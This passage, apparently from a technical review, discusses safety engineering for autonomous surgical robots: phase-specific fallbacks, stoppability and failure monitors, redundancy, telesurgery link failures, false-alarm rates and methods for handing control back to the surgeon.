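| Peeling the gallbladder off the liver | Turn off the current, withdraw the working tip and keep lifting. If the liver bleeds, hand over at once | The raw surface needs to stay in view, and bleeding makes waiting unsafe |
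| Bagging the gallbladder and taking it out | Hold, then hand over | If the liver surface is dry, the patient can wait for many minutes |

This scheme works only if the phase is identified correctly, which Yee and colleagues' appendix-removing robot could not do on its own. A robot that misidentifies the phase might back away from a half-closed clip, which could be worse than having no phase-specific fallback. The surgeon should therefore confirm each change of phase. If the phase is uncertain, holding still with the current off is a reasonable default.

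### Could the robot stop safely from here?

Engineers who work on humanoid robots have put this problem into mathematical form, because a walking robot falls over when someone cuts its power. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, start with a fixed fallback controller, a program that takes over after a stop and tries to bring the robot to a safe resting pose. They then define

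V(x) = the probability that the fallback controller, starting from state x, reaches a safe end state within a set time without an accident on the way

The robot is "safely stoppable" if V(x) is at least a chosen threshold, α. Whether it meets this threshold depends on both the robot's state and the fallback controller, so a better controller makes more states safely stoppable.

Nobody can calculate V exactly for a robot with 29 joints, so Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate it. Their humanoid picked an object off a conveyor cart, carried it and put it down. They loaded recorded moments from this task into a simulator, ran the fallback from each one, and noted whether the robot fell or hit something. In most failures, the upper body struck something while the robot was stopping. The risk was highest during picking and placing. Because dangerous moments were rare, they sampled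 more densely where the network had been making mistakes. They then needed over 40% fewer labelled moments to reach nearly the same accuracy.

In five new runs with the real robot, the network recognised 94.1% of the unstoppable moments and 70.0% of the stoppable ones. Changing the threshold raises one rate but lowers the other. In simulation, with one setting, the network recognised 99.4% of unstoppable moments but only 62.1% of stoppable ones.

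Sun and colleagues argue that detection above 99% meets the requirements of SIL 2, an industrial grade for the reliability of safety functions. That seems too generous, because the 99% comes from simulation, and in another simulated test, raising the friction beyond the usual range cut detection from 88.8% to 74.7%. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, say its output is a probabilistic confidence that falls short of a certifiable guarantee.

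For surgery, the definition itself would have to change. The state x would have to include the tissue, the clips, any bleeding and the time on the clamp, as well as the positions of the robot's joints. One resting pose would not do for every phase, and the end state would have to last until help arrived. A surgical version might be

V_i(x, phase) = the probability that fallback i reaches a state that is safe for this phase, without injuring the patient on the way, and that the patient then stays safe for another W minutes

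W is the time the surgeon needs to take over. The robot would choose the fallback with the highest V_i. It could also make this calculation before an irreversible step. Before driving a needle through a vessel, for example, it would check that it could finish or back out from every point along the way. If no fallback reached the threshold, it would not start.

Estimating these probabilities would be much harder in surgery than for the humanoid, because tissue stretches, tears and bleeds, and it differs from patient to patient. If a change in friction can disrupt the humanoid's monitor, an error in the simulated strength of an inflamed vessel wall could do the same in surgery. False alarms also do more harm, because every unnecessary pause while a kidney is clamped uses up part of the time limit.

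### Functions that have to keep working

Ordinary machine safety is based on the assumption that a machine without power is harmless. Ding and colleagues use the term "fail-passive gap" for the problem of a safe state that needs working motors and control. They could calculate failure rates for the electronics that send a stop signal to their humanoid robot, but not for the robot's ability to stop and stay upright.

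Brakes can hold up a surgical arm when it stops, but a braked arm cannot yield as the patient breathes, finish closing a clip, or adjust the pressure on a bleeding vessel. If the patient's safety depends on one of these functions, that function must be fail-operational, meaning it keeps working after a fault.

To keep a function running when stopping it would be dangerous, the robot needs a second power supply, computer or motor that can take over. Duplicating the power switches, as in an emergency stop, does not help, because either switch can then stop the robot by accident. Sensors are harder to back up, because a disagreement between two of them may not show which one is right. The robot therefore needs a third sensor or some other way to identify the faulty one.

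Adding a second controller often improves reliability less than it seems to, because a software bug or an overheated cabinet can disable both at once. If each controller fails once in 10,000 operations and the failures are completely independent, both will fail in the same operation once in 100 million. Ding and colleagues describe a conservative assumption in which 10% of failures have a common cause. On that assumption, both would fail in about one operation in 100,000, which is only ten times less often than a single controller.

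An instrument a few millimetres wide also has little room for spare parts. Devices that need no power are often better, such as clips that lock shut or a spring-loaded clamp that stays on the artery. The robot can then lose all power without releasing the vessel, although someone still has to remove the clamp in time. The camera, its light and their power supply are probably the best candidates for full duplication, because a surgeon who cannot see the tissue has few good options.

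### When the power or the network link fails

Remote surgery provides the best evidence on these failures, even though a surgeon steers the robot throughout. *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* (Artifon, Kfouri and colleagues, 2026) reports five operations in São Paulo with the surgeon about 5 kilometres from the patient. During a hysterectomy, the power at the patient's hospital briefly failed, and a backup supply kept the robot and the network running. Near the end of a prostate removal, a cable at the patient's end came loose, and the surgeon's console lost contact with the robot although the network was still working. A surgeon at the bedside took over and completed the last 10 minutes or so without complications.

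In Wang and colleagues' trial, surgeons completed 32 operations over distances of 1,000 to 2,800 kilometres without once switching to local control. This is encouraging, but with only 32 operations, the true failure rate could be as high as about 9%. The trial's one equipment failure happened in the group having on-site robotic surgery, when a piece of equipment crushed a connecting cable before the patient was anaesthetised. The operation was postponed for three days. In both studies, cables close to the robot caused more trouble than the long-distance network.

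A second network line helps if the long-distance connection fails. In *Construction of redundant communications to enhance safety against communication interruptions*, researchers repeatedly shut down and restored one of two lines while surgeons operated on pigs. The system switched lines 175 times in 16 operations. The surgeons noticed 15 abnormalities, but none coincided with a switch.

A slow link can be more dangerous than a dead one because the robot keeps following outdated commands. The Japan Surgical Society's *Clinical practice guidelines for telesurgery, 2nd Edition* (Mori, Hirano and colleagues, 2026) limit the added delay to 100 milliseconds. A Brazilian chest surgery team allowed 200, according to *Implementation and preliminary clinical application of a robotic thoracic telesurgery program*. An instrument moving at 20 millimetres per second travels 2 millimetres in 100 milliseconds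 and 4 in 200. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* reports an average delay of 164 milliseconds in operations between Asia and the Middle East, which would meet the Brazilian limit but not the Japanese one. Neither set of operations shows how well switching to local control works in an emergency, because those between Asia and the Middle East had no network failures and the Brazilian team never had to use its plan for switching.

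If the link fails completely, a purely teleoperated robot has no new commands and can do little except hold still. A robot with its own controller at the bedside can also finish closing a clip and then wait. It should not start the next step, because it has lost its remote supervisor.

The most important safeguard is a surgeon at the bedside. Mori and colleagues require one who can finish the operation without the remote surgeon, as well as the staff and equipment for keyhole or open surgery. The local team decides whether to stop. Japan does not currently allow remote surgery without a surgeon on site. Wang and colleagues also put a second console in the patient's operating room, which solves the problem if the link is lost but not if the robot breaks.

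The local team may have to work without the remote surgeon's advice. *Pioneering telesurgery in gynecology*, an account of a remote hysterectomy in Europe, reports that the sound was sometimes poor and warns that bedside assistants might lose all contact with the surgeon. Mori and colleagues call for a separate emergency channel, such as a mobile phone. In São Paulo, the consent form told patients which network failures could lead the bedside surgeon to take over.

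At the remote hospitals that ARPA-H hopes to reach with its stroke robots, W could grow from the few minutes a surgeon needs to change places to the time it takes to transfer the patient. Few procedures inside a brain artery could safely be left half-finished for that long.

### May a robot act without human control in an emergency?

Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*, argue that this might sometimes be right. They generally want surgeons to have "meaningful human control", which requires enough time and information to make a judgement and override the robot. Someone who approves whatever appears on a screen does not have it. This control protects patients and makes clear who is responsible when something goes wrong.

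Doctors also have a duty to act for the patient's benefit, and Ficuciello and colleagues note that the two duties could conflict. Their example is severe bleeding from an aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery. A robot working inside the blood vessels might one day stabilise the patient faster than a human could. If waiting for a surgeon's decision would harm the patient more than it protected them, the duty to help would support letting the robot act.

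They therefore propose a new category, "restricted unconditional autonomy", between levels 3 and 4. The robot would choose and carry out a plan for one limited emergency task, and the surgeon could not block it. In a milder version, the robot's plan would go ahead unless the surgeon vetoed it within a short time. They present both versions as speculative, and suggest that comparisons of human and robot performance could one day justify the stronger one.

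The need for speed justifies letting the robot act without waiting for the surgeon's approval, but not removing the surgeon's veto, because being able to interrupt the robot does not slow it down. The veto is most valuable in an emergency, when blood may cover the camera and the anatomy may look unlike anything the robot has encountered.

False alarms make this worse. Suppose catastrophic bleeding occurs in one operation in 1,000, and the robot detects every case but also raises a false alarm in 1% of the other operations. It would intervene unnecessarily about ten times for every real emergency. Acting on every alarm would be worthwhile only if the average benefit in a real emergency were more than ten times the average harm from a false alarm. Nobody in the room could have prevented that harm, which also makes it harder to say who is responsible.

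A defender could reply that humans would still exercise control, but earlier. The surgeon could diagnose the bleeding and switch on the emergency function for that patient, which would remove most of the false alarms. The patient could consent in advance where possible. Medicine already accepts something similar in implanted defibrillators, which shock a dangerous heart rhythm without anyone approving the shock. A veto can also cause harm, because a startled surgeon might stop the robot while a clip is half closed.

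This reply justifies letting a robot finish an action that takes a second or two after someone tells it to stop, but only if the motors are under control and the target is not in doubt. For anything longer, the default plan with a veto is nearly as fast and much less risky. The case for removing the veto would need evidence that a robot can outperform a surgeon in such an emergency, and Ficuciello and colleagues offer none.

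## How does the robot detect that something is wrong?

A robot detects problems by comparing its sensor readings with the values it should be getting. The simplest monitors compare one number, such as a motor current, with a fixed limit, while the most elaborate use a neural network trained on recordings of normal operation. Simple monitors are fast and easy to test, but they catch only faults that change the numbers they measure, so limits on speed and force won't catch a robot that smoothly clips the wrong duct.

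### Timers, duplicate sensors and limits

A watchdog timer stops the robot when a regular signal goes missing. It can catch a crashed program or a stalled connection within a fraction of a second, such as the 3.7-minute loss of feedback during the pig gallbladder operation. It does not catch bad commands that arrive on time. It can also miss a frozen camera that keeps sending the same picture, so the robot needs a second check that the picture is changing. Real video always contains some noise, so two identical frames in a row are suspicious.

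Comparing duplicate sensors can reveal other kinds of fault. A joint may have one position sensor on the motor and another on the joint itself. If their readings differ by more than a set tolerance, a cable may have slipped or a sensor may have failed. The tolerance is hard to choose in keyhole instruments because the thin cables that drive the tip stretch and rub, so the tip never follows the motor exactly. A tight tolerance causes constant alarms, while a loose one leaves real faults undetected.

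Limits on force, speed and workspace work in a similar way. Designers often require several readings over the limit before the robot stops, so that a brief electrical spike does not interrupt the operation. If the robot takes 100 readings a second, waiting for two more adds 0.02 seconds, during which a tool moving at 20 millimetres per second travels 0.4 millimetres. That delay is usually acceptable if it prevents unnecessary stops. Force limits are harder to set than speed limits, because pushing a needle through tissue takes force even when nothing is wrong.

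These monitors also provide little information about whether an action worked. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a closed gripper does not prove a secure grasp. Likewise, a clip applier's jaws can close fully beside the artery instead of around it.

### Has the bone moved since the scan?

A bone-milling robot needs to monitor the patient as well as itself. ROBODOC, which surgeons first used on patients in 1992, followed a plan drawn on a CT scan. According to teaching slides from Queen's University, surgeons put pins into the bone before the scan, and the robot then found the same pins in the operating room to match the scan to the patient, a step called registration. After registration, the robot cut by coordinates alone, so if the leg shifted by 3 millimetres, the cavity for the implant would be 3 millimetres out of place.

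ROBODOC had a bone-motion monitor. Fan and colleagues describe a reference marker set about 5 millimetres deep in the bone, which the robot could track accurately despite debris and fluid. If the bone moved too far, milling stopped and the team had to repeat the registration.

*Evidence for robots* cites a series of ROBODOC hip replacements by Schulz and colleagues in which nine of 97 operations (9.3%) had a technical complication. In five of them (about one in 20 of all operations), the monitor paused the milling as designed, and the only consequence was a slightly longer operation. The monitor did not prevent more serious damage in the other four: two cracked thigh bones, a damaged hip socket and a gouge in the bony prominence at the top of the thigh. This is not surprising, because a bone-motion monitor does not check whether the plan was right or whether the cutter will hit something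 on its way to the target.

A marker can also work loose. *Pitfalls with the MAKO Robotic-Arm-Assisted Total Knee Arthroplasty* warns that this can make a knee robot's data inaccurate. If the robot stops when the marker moves, a loose marker will probably cause an unnecessary pause, but the danger is greater if the robot follows the marker.

A newer approach is for the robot to follow the bone as it moves instead of stopping. The patent *Bone motion tracking system* describes a robot that continuously updates its registration as the bone moves, so that cutting can continue. *Real-time intraoperative motion-following robotic assistance improves efficiency and accuracy in total knee* reports that most knee robots still rely on a holder to keep the leg rigid while a fixed camera monitors trackers on the bones, and compares this arrangement with a motion-following robot. Following the bone requires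 the robot to measure how far and in which direction it has moved many times a second, whereas a robot that stops only has to detect movement. Any error in those measurements causes an error in the cut.

None of these trackers helps if the registration was wrong from the start. *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* (Cho, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports that robots typically carry out their plans without an independent check of the registration. It describes one automatic check, for matching X-rays to a CT scan, that failed in over 6% of cases even in the application it was designed for. A simpler precaution is to touch a known point on the bone with a tracked probe before cutting and compare its position with the one recorded earlier.

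Soft tissue has no rigid surface to hold a marker. The kidney robot therefore took a new image after every cut, but between images it could not detect that the kidney had shifted.

### Forbidden zones that slow the tool down

The simplest forbidden zone is a boundary around a vessel at which the tool must stop. A fast tool, however, needs some distance to stop. A control barrier function solves this problem by lowering the permitted speed as the tool gets closer. Engineers first define

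h(x) = distance from the tool to the vessel − safety margin

Here x is the position of the tool, and h is the distance it has to spare. The controller must then always satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which the spare distance h changes, which is negative when the tool approaches the vessel. The constant α sets how fast the robot lets the tool approach. Suppose α is 2 per second and the margin is 1 millimetre. When the tool is 4 millimetres away, h is 3 millimetres, so the tool can approach at up to 6 millimetres per second. At 1.5 millimetres away, h is 0.5 millimetres and the limit is 1 millimetre per second. At the margin, the limit is zero. A tool that always moved at the limit would take about 0.9 seconds to get from 4 millimetres to 1.5, and in theory it would never reach the margin.

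A software filter between the controller and the motors enforces the rule. Many times a second, it replaces the movement requested by the controller with the closest one that satisfies the rule. The rule limits only movement towards the vessel, so the tool can still slide past or back away at full speed. Large corrections also serve as a warning that the controller is directing the tool somewhere it should not go.

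Breathing moves the vessel, so the software has to account for the vessel's speed as well as the tool's. If the tool is 1.5 millimetres away and the vessel is moving towards it at 3 millimetres per second, the gap is allowed to shrink by only 1 millimetre per second, so the tool has to retreat at 2 millimetres per second. If the software treated the vessel as stationary, it would let the tool advance at 1 millimetre per second, and the gap would close at 4 millimetres per second.

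Like any region limit, the rule is only as reliable as the robot's map. Suppose the map places the artery 3 millimetres too far from the tool. When the tool touches the artery, the calculated distance is still 3 millimetres, h is 2, and the rule permits an approach speed of 4 millimetres per second. The tool could cut into the artery without triggering an alarm, and the mathematical guarantee would still hold for the artery's mapped position.

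A wider margin helps if engineers can put a limit on the mapping error. To keep 1 millimetre of real clearance despite a 3-millimetre error, they would need a 4-millimetre margin. Cho and colleagues describe a method that displays how confidence in the registration varies across the area of a tumour operation, and a robot could widen its margins where confidence is low. But the duct and artery that lead to the gallbladder are often only a few millimetres apart, and wide margins would leave no room to work. The robot also has to touch the artery to clip it, so it must switch off the forbidden zone around the vessel it has identified as the target. This removes the protection just when a wrong identification would do the most harm.

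### Monitors for learned controllers

A learned controller, such as the one that removed the rabbits' appendices, may not produce an explicit plan that a monitor could check, so researchers look for indirect signs of trouble. One method trains several copies of the controller and measures how much their proposed movements disagree. Another measures how unfamiliar the current image is relative to the training images. A step-aware error detector accounts for the current step, because releasing the needle is an error while the robot is passing it through tissue but not when the robot is putting it down.

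In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods with their own, which uses a world model. A world model is a network that learns how a scene normally changes in response to the robot's commands. Theirs takes four recent camera frames and the next four commands, and the monitor scores how improbable the resulting image is. If the robot commands its gripper to lift but the tissue stays where it is, the score goes up.

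The model learns only from successful demonstrations, which avoids having to collect examples of every possible failure. The alarm threshold for each task is the highest score from 19 successful runs by the robot. If the next successful run is similar to those 19, it has at most a 1-in-20 chance of scoring higher than all of them and setting off a false alarm. This guarantee no longer holds if the next patient's tissue looks different.

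Huang and colleagues tested their monitor and two others on 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones. They simulated two of the tasks, picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post. For the other two, pulling back tissue and inserting a small tube, they used a real da Vinci Research Kit with synthetic tissue. The table compares the three monitors. For any monitor that worked from a single camera, it shows results from the camera mounted near the instrument's tip. All three raised false alarms in 2.5% of the successful runs.

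| Failure | World model | Unfamiliar images | Disagreement between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood on the lens (needle task) | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Dropped needle | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Needle slips in the jaws | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Arm moves differently from the command (needle task) | 20 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Frozen camera | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
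| All 320 failures | 95.6% | 61.9% | 32.2% |

Disagreement between models is a poor safeguard on its own, because controllers trained on the same demonstrations can all make the same mistake. Detecting unfamiliar images works well for blood on the lens but fails when each individual image looks normal, as with a frozen camera. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple dedicated check may be enough to catch a frozen camera. They also tested a general-purpose model that interprets video and text. It detected only 17.8% of the failures and raised false alarms in 16.2% of the successful runs.

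The 95.6% detection rate probably overstates how well the world model would do in an operation. Huang and colleagues caused 230 of the failures deliberately, for example by forcing the gripper open. The monitor detected 87.8% of the 90 failures that the controller produced by itself. Camera position mattered even more, with detection falling to 46.2% when a fixed camera showed the whole workspace. ZME Science reports that the wrist cameras on a similar research robot were too bulky to fit through keyhole ports, so a hospital might have to rely on something closer to the fixed view. The 2.5% false-alarm rate is also uncertain because it comes from only two false alarms in 80 runs, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 9%.

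The alarm came on average 0.98 seconds after the failure began. In that time, a tool moving at the kidney robot's cutting speed of 2 millimetres per second would travel about 2 millimetres, which is within a 6-millimetre margin. At the appendix robot's limit of 50 millimetres per second, it would travel about 49 millimetres. The delay also varied widely. It was 0.07 seconds when there was blood on the lens, but 3.44 seconds when the needle started in an unfamiliar position.

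### Detecting errors step by step

*Real-Time Multimodal Activity-Aware Error Detection in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Roodabeh, Li and Alemzadeh, 2026) describes a step-aware detector for robots that a surgeon steers. The system combines video with written descriptions of each surgical gesture and its typical errors, and can also use measurements of the instruments' movements. It looks for errors such as a needle slipping in tissue or an instrument leaving the camera's view.

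The F1 score combines the share of errors that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are right, and a perfect score is 1. The best version scored 0.760 on practice suturing in a laboratory and 0.746 on videos of real operations. Information about the current step helps modestly. On the laboratory data, the descriptions of gestures and errors raised the score from 0.719 to 0.745, and adding the movement measurements raised it to 0.760.

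An F1 score does not count the times a monitor correctly raises no alarm, which is most of what a monitor does in an operating room. Roodabeh and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate. On the real operations, their best detector classified 62.3% of the two-second video clips correctly. About 60% of those clips contain no error, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right almost as often.

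They do not report a warning time either. The software takes about 0.036 seconds to process each clip, but it starts a new clip only every 1.2 seconds, so if an error begins just after one clip ends, more than a second may pass before the next. The software is fast enough to warn a surgeon about a badly held needle, but too slow to stop a cut.

### Can a monitor warn before the failure?

Research on robots outside surgery suggests that some warning may be possible. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a monitor that reads signals inside the controller's neural network. On a real robot working at a stove, it caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in eight successful attempts. Its alarms came a median of two seconds before the human operator stopped the robot. The operator typically stepped in about two seconds after things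 started to go wrong, so the alarms did not necessarily come before the failure began. In a second task with two cups, the monitor caught all six failures involving the second cup but missed all four involving the first, which ended before the robot reached any situation the monitor had learned.

Failed attempts often last longer than successful ones, so a monitor can score well on early warning just by raising its estimate of danger as time passes. *EgoOddball* (2026) cites an experiment in which a program that only counted the robot's blocks of movement scored a perfect 1.000, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. When the same researchers limited this advantage, another monitor's score fell from 0.979 to 0.637. Surgical studies should therefore compare successful and failed attempts over the same length of time.

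Combining monitors can catch more failures, since each misses different ones. However, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) warns that raising an alarm whenever any one of them triggers can also increase false alarms. When Huang and colleagues added the unfamiliar-image monitor to their own, detection rose from 95.6% to 97.2%, and false alarms rose slightly, from 2.5% to 3.8%.

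Longer operations, like additional monitors, raise the chance of a false alarm. If a monitor has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm in each short task, and an operation consists of 17 such tasks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.975¹⁷, or about 35%, so a rate that looks excellent in a laboratory test could interrupt about a third of operations.

### SRT-H, a robot that corrects itself

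A robot can also use error detection to correct its own mistakes. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, tested this at Johns Hopkins University on the clipping and cutting steps of gallbladder removal. They used eight gallbladders from dead pigs that had played no part in the training. The robot completed the steps on all eight without human intervention, apart from staff loading clips and changing instruments. (Medical Design Briefs mistakenly calls this robot STAR, which is the older robot that stitched pig bowel.)

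SRT-H has two levels, each a neural network. The lower one turns camera images and a short written instruction into arm movements. The higher one chooses the instruction. Every 3 seconds, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, it looks at the five latest images from the main camera and produces three outputs: the next step, a yes-or-no flag for whether the robot needs a correction, and a corrective instruction such as "move the right gripper away from me". If the flag is on, the lower network gets the corrective instruction instead of the next step.

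During training, an operator deliberately put the robot into bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and then demonstrated how to recover. The project's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), shows the clip applier approaching both the duct and the artery before the higher network redirects it to one of them. In another video, it overshoots its target and comes back. ZME Science reports an average of about six such corrections per gallbladder, so without them the robot might well have failed in most of the experiments.

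*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports 95% accuracy for the correction flag and 70% for the corrective instructions. The 95% is hard to interpret, because if the robot needs a correction in only one check out of 20, a flag that never turned on would also be 95% accurate. Nearly a third of the corrective instructions were wrong. After a missed grasp, the robot can recover from a wrong instruction if it gets another try 3 seconds later, but it can't retry after cutting the wrong duct.

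SRT-H shows that a robot can recover from small, reversible errors, but it provides much less evidence that a robot can catch dangerous ones. Eight successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31%. The gallbladders did not bleed or move with breathing. The two networks also learned from the same demonstrations and share the main camera, so an unusual arrangement of ducts could mislead both. The lower network would then clip the wrong structure, and the higher one would not correct the mistake. ZME Science reports that the researchers plan to add uncertainty estimates, which could let the robot ask for help.

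### RoboAssist's independent supervisor

One way to avoid shared mistakes is to give the monitor its own sensors and the authority to override everything else. In *RoboAssist*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor for a humanoid robot that fetches and hands over surgical supplies. They tested it in a mock operating room, and the robot does not operate on patients, but the design could carry over to robots that do.

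RoboAssist has three layers of protection. The first slows the robot as it walks towards the surgeon's working area and stops it at the edge. The second uses a model that interprets images to look for risky movements during a handover. The third is the independent supervisor, which ignores the cameras and the robot's plan. It checks only for abnormal force, joints moving too fast, and joints that keep oscillating. Like an emergency stop, its stop holds until someone resets it:

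stopped now = fault now OR (stopped before AND no outside reset)

No other part of the software can cancel it.

Jia and colleagues tested the supervisor with hazards in a blind spot. The robot responded protectively in two of five trials with the supervisor switched off and in all five with it on. The sample is small, but the difference has a clear explanation, since a force sensor works in places the camera does not cover. The force-based response took about 0.02 seconds and the image-based one took 4.8 seconds, although the two times are not strictly comparable because they were measured from different starting events. Still, a monitor that takes several seconds to interpret a scene cannot be the only protection against a moving tool.

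The drawback is that force rises only after contact. Any unexpected contact is a good reason for a robot handing over scissors to stop. But a robot operating on tissue is in contact nearly all the time, and a blade can open a thin vessel with very little force. An independent supervisor for surgery would need additional signals, such as the vessel map from a second camera, and these would expose it to some of the same errors as the controller.

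### Why most alarms may be false

The problem with the catastrophic-bleeding alarm applies to every monitor that looks for rare dangers. Suppose that 1 check in 1,000 is truly unsafe. The monitor has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it catches 95% of unsafe moments, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it stays silent in 99% of safe ones. These figures are illustrative, but not far from those in the best laboratory studies. In 100,000 checks:

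| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are correct. If the monitor checks once per second, the team will get about 36 false alarms and three or four real ones an hour. A surgeon who has dismissed ten false alarms in a row has good reason to expect the next to be false too, and may press "resume" when the alarm is real.

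Raising the threshold makes each alarm more likely to be right, but the monitor usually misses more real danger. The best improvement would be a monitor with fewer false alarms at the same sensitivity. With a specificity of 99.9%, about half of the alarms would be right. Requiring two alarms in a row would also reduce false alarms, but it would delay the warning. If false alarms were independent of each other, about 90% of the remaining alarms would be right, and the monitor would still catch 90% of unsafe moments. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because smoke that triggers one check is likely to trigger the next.

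Several alarm thresholds would probably work better than one, because some false alarms have worse consequences than others. Crossing a low threshold could slow the robot without disturbing anyone, while crossing a higher one could stop it and call the surgeon. The fallback could depend on the phase of the operation.

The monitor will also be more useful when errors are common. If conditions are unsafe at 1 in 50 checks just before the robot closes a clip or makes a cut, about 66% of the same monitor's alarms at that point would be correct. Pausing then does little harm, since the robot has not yet taken the irreversible action. It therefore makes sense for the monitor to be more sensitive just before each irreversible action and less sensitive while the tool moves through open space.

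## How does control pass from the robot to the surgeon?

Control passes to the surgeon either because the surgeon decides to step in or because the robot stops and requests help. The surgeon may then do anything from clicking a button to steering every movement. Full steering is the hardest to start safely because the surgeon's handles rarely match the position and angle of the instruments, and the surgeon first has to work out what the robot was doing.

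### Who starts a takeover?

Leaving surgeons to decide when to take over puts a heavy burden on them, because they have to watch the robot continuously and predict its next move, according to *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025). The robot can instead request help when its measured uncertainty gets too high. A surgical robot needs both methods, since a surgeon can miss an error and the robot's uncertainty can be low when it is wrong.

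The robot can also request a handover at the wrong time. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* warns that a robot that copes badly with unexpected events may hand over control when nobody wants it to, which can be dangerous. A late request is probably worse. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) explains that in long tasks, small errors can each look plausible until they add up and leave no time to recover. It recommends tying requests to explicit signals, such as the controller's uncertainty or the precision a step requires. A robot about to place a clip in a 3-millimetre gap would then request help sooner than one moving through open space.

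*A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* describes how research on automated cars separates optional takeovers from compulsory ones. In surgery, a takeover is optional when the surgeon would rather place the next stitch by hand, so the robot can finish the current stitch first. It is compulsory when the surgeon sees the needle heading for the wrong vessel and must take over immediately.

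### Five ways to step in

| Form | Who starts it | What the surgeon needs to see | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval between steps | The robot, by pausing | The result of the last step and the plan for the next | Confirms, orders a repeat or switches to manual control |
| Spoken or on-screen correction | Usually the surgeon | The robot's target and direction of movement | Gives a short instruction or rejects the plan |
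| Shared steering | The surgeon, often with a pedal | The live tissue, and which movements the robot controls | Moves the handles with or against the robot's guidance |
| Full teleoperation | Either | The live tissue, and what each instrument is holding | Engages the handles and steers everything |
| Guiding the arm by hand | The surgeon or bedside assistant | The arm, the port and, if possible, the tip on a screen | Releases the arm and moves it directly |

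The main advantage of approval between steps is that the tool is at rest while the surgeon decides. Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues (2025), in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations*, use the same method for an industrial robot that tightens bolts on pipes. They warn that the operator can approve a faulty step, because the operator sees only the tightening torque and a camera picture, which would not reveal a leaking joint. A surgeon approving a row of stitches in the bowel has much the same problem.

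Spoken control is an old idea in surgery. *Interaction Control for Autonomous Robotic Surgery* (Ferraguti, 2015) describes AESOP, a camera-holding arm on an early surgical robot called Zeus, which moved right on a spoken command and continued until the surgeon said "stop". *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025) lists a newer interface that lets surgeons direct an automatic da Vinci camera in ordinary language. Commands that run until the surgeon says "stop" suit a camera better than a blade, because if saying and recognising the word takes one second, a tool moving at 10 millimetres per second travels another 10 millimetres. Instructions for small, fixed movements are safer. The two networks in SRT-H, the gallbladder robot, already communicate through short written corrections, so a surgeon could in principle supply one when the higher network makes a bad choice.

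In shared steering, the simplest method is a weighted sum, which *Share control of surgery robot master manipulator guiding tool* describes:

command = a · (surgeon's movement) + (1 − a) · (robot's movement)

Suppose a is 0.5 and the robot is advancing a needle at 4 millimetres per second. If the surgeon pulls back at 4 millimetres per second, the needle stands still, and only a faster pull will reverse it. That is a poor way to take over in an emergency, so the surgeon needs a pedal or similar control that sets a to 1 immediately.

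Guiding forces avoid this conflict. The handle gently pushes the surgeon's hand towards the robot's planned path, but the surgeon can override the push. *An Open-Source ROS 2 Framework for Shared Control in Surgical Teleoperation* (2026) cites experiments in which such forces made control faster and more accurate, with less effort. The surgeon and robot can also divide the movement between them. In *Confidence-based Intent Prediction for Teleoperation in Bimanual Robotic Suturing* (2025), the surgeon chooses where the needle goes in and presses a pedal to make the robot turn the needle perpendicular to the wound.

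A surgeon can guide an arm by hand only if its motors yield to a push. *Event based Adaptive Control of 7 DoF Serial Robot for Teleoperated MIS* points out that surgical robots need this mode anyway, because staff use it to position the arms before surgery and move them away afterwards. Hand guiding is a natural way to take over a bone-cutting arm, but it is awkward in keyhole surgery because the instrument's tip swings the opposite way to its outer end.

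### Why engaging the handles can jerk the tool

During an autonomous step, the instruments move while the handles stay where the surgeon left them. A common control method links each handle to its tool as though a spring and a shock absorber joined them. If both are at rest when the surgeon takes over, the force on the tool is

F = K · (x_handle − x_tool)

Here K is the stiffness of the virtual spring, and each x is a position, scaled so that the two positions can be compared. In Ferraguti's experiment, the handle and tool were about 8 centimetres apart at the switch, and K was 50 newtons per metre. Without a remedy, the spring would have suddenly pulled the tool with a force of about 4 newtons. An aortic repair robot tested in Shanghai halts at half that force to avoid piercing the vessel.

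One remedy is to have motors move the handle to match the tool before the software connects the two. The surgeon has to wait for this alignment, which may be unacceptable in an emergency, and Ferraguti warns that grabbing the handle too early can make it unstable. The controller in Pagliara and colleagues' bolting robot adds a useful backup by ignoring any commanded pose that is too far from the arm's current one.

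Clutching avoids the wait. A clutch pedal disconnects the handles from the instruments so that the surgeon can reposition both hands, much as people lift a computer mouse when they run out of desk. When the surgeon reconnects, the software records the offset L and subtracts it:

F = K · (x_handle − x_tool − L)

The force then starts at zero. Ferraguti objects that the surgeon has to compensate for the offset mentally throughout the emergency, and that the forces at the handle become misleading. This objection seems strongest for offsets in angle. Surgeons who use a clutch already work with offsets in position, but if the handle points up while the needle points left, turning the wrist rotates the needle about an unexpected axis.

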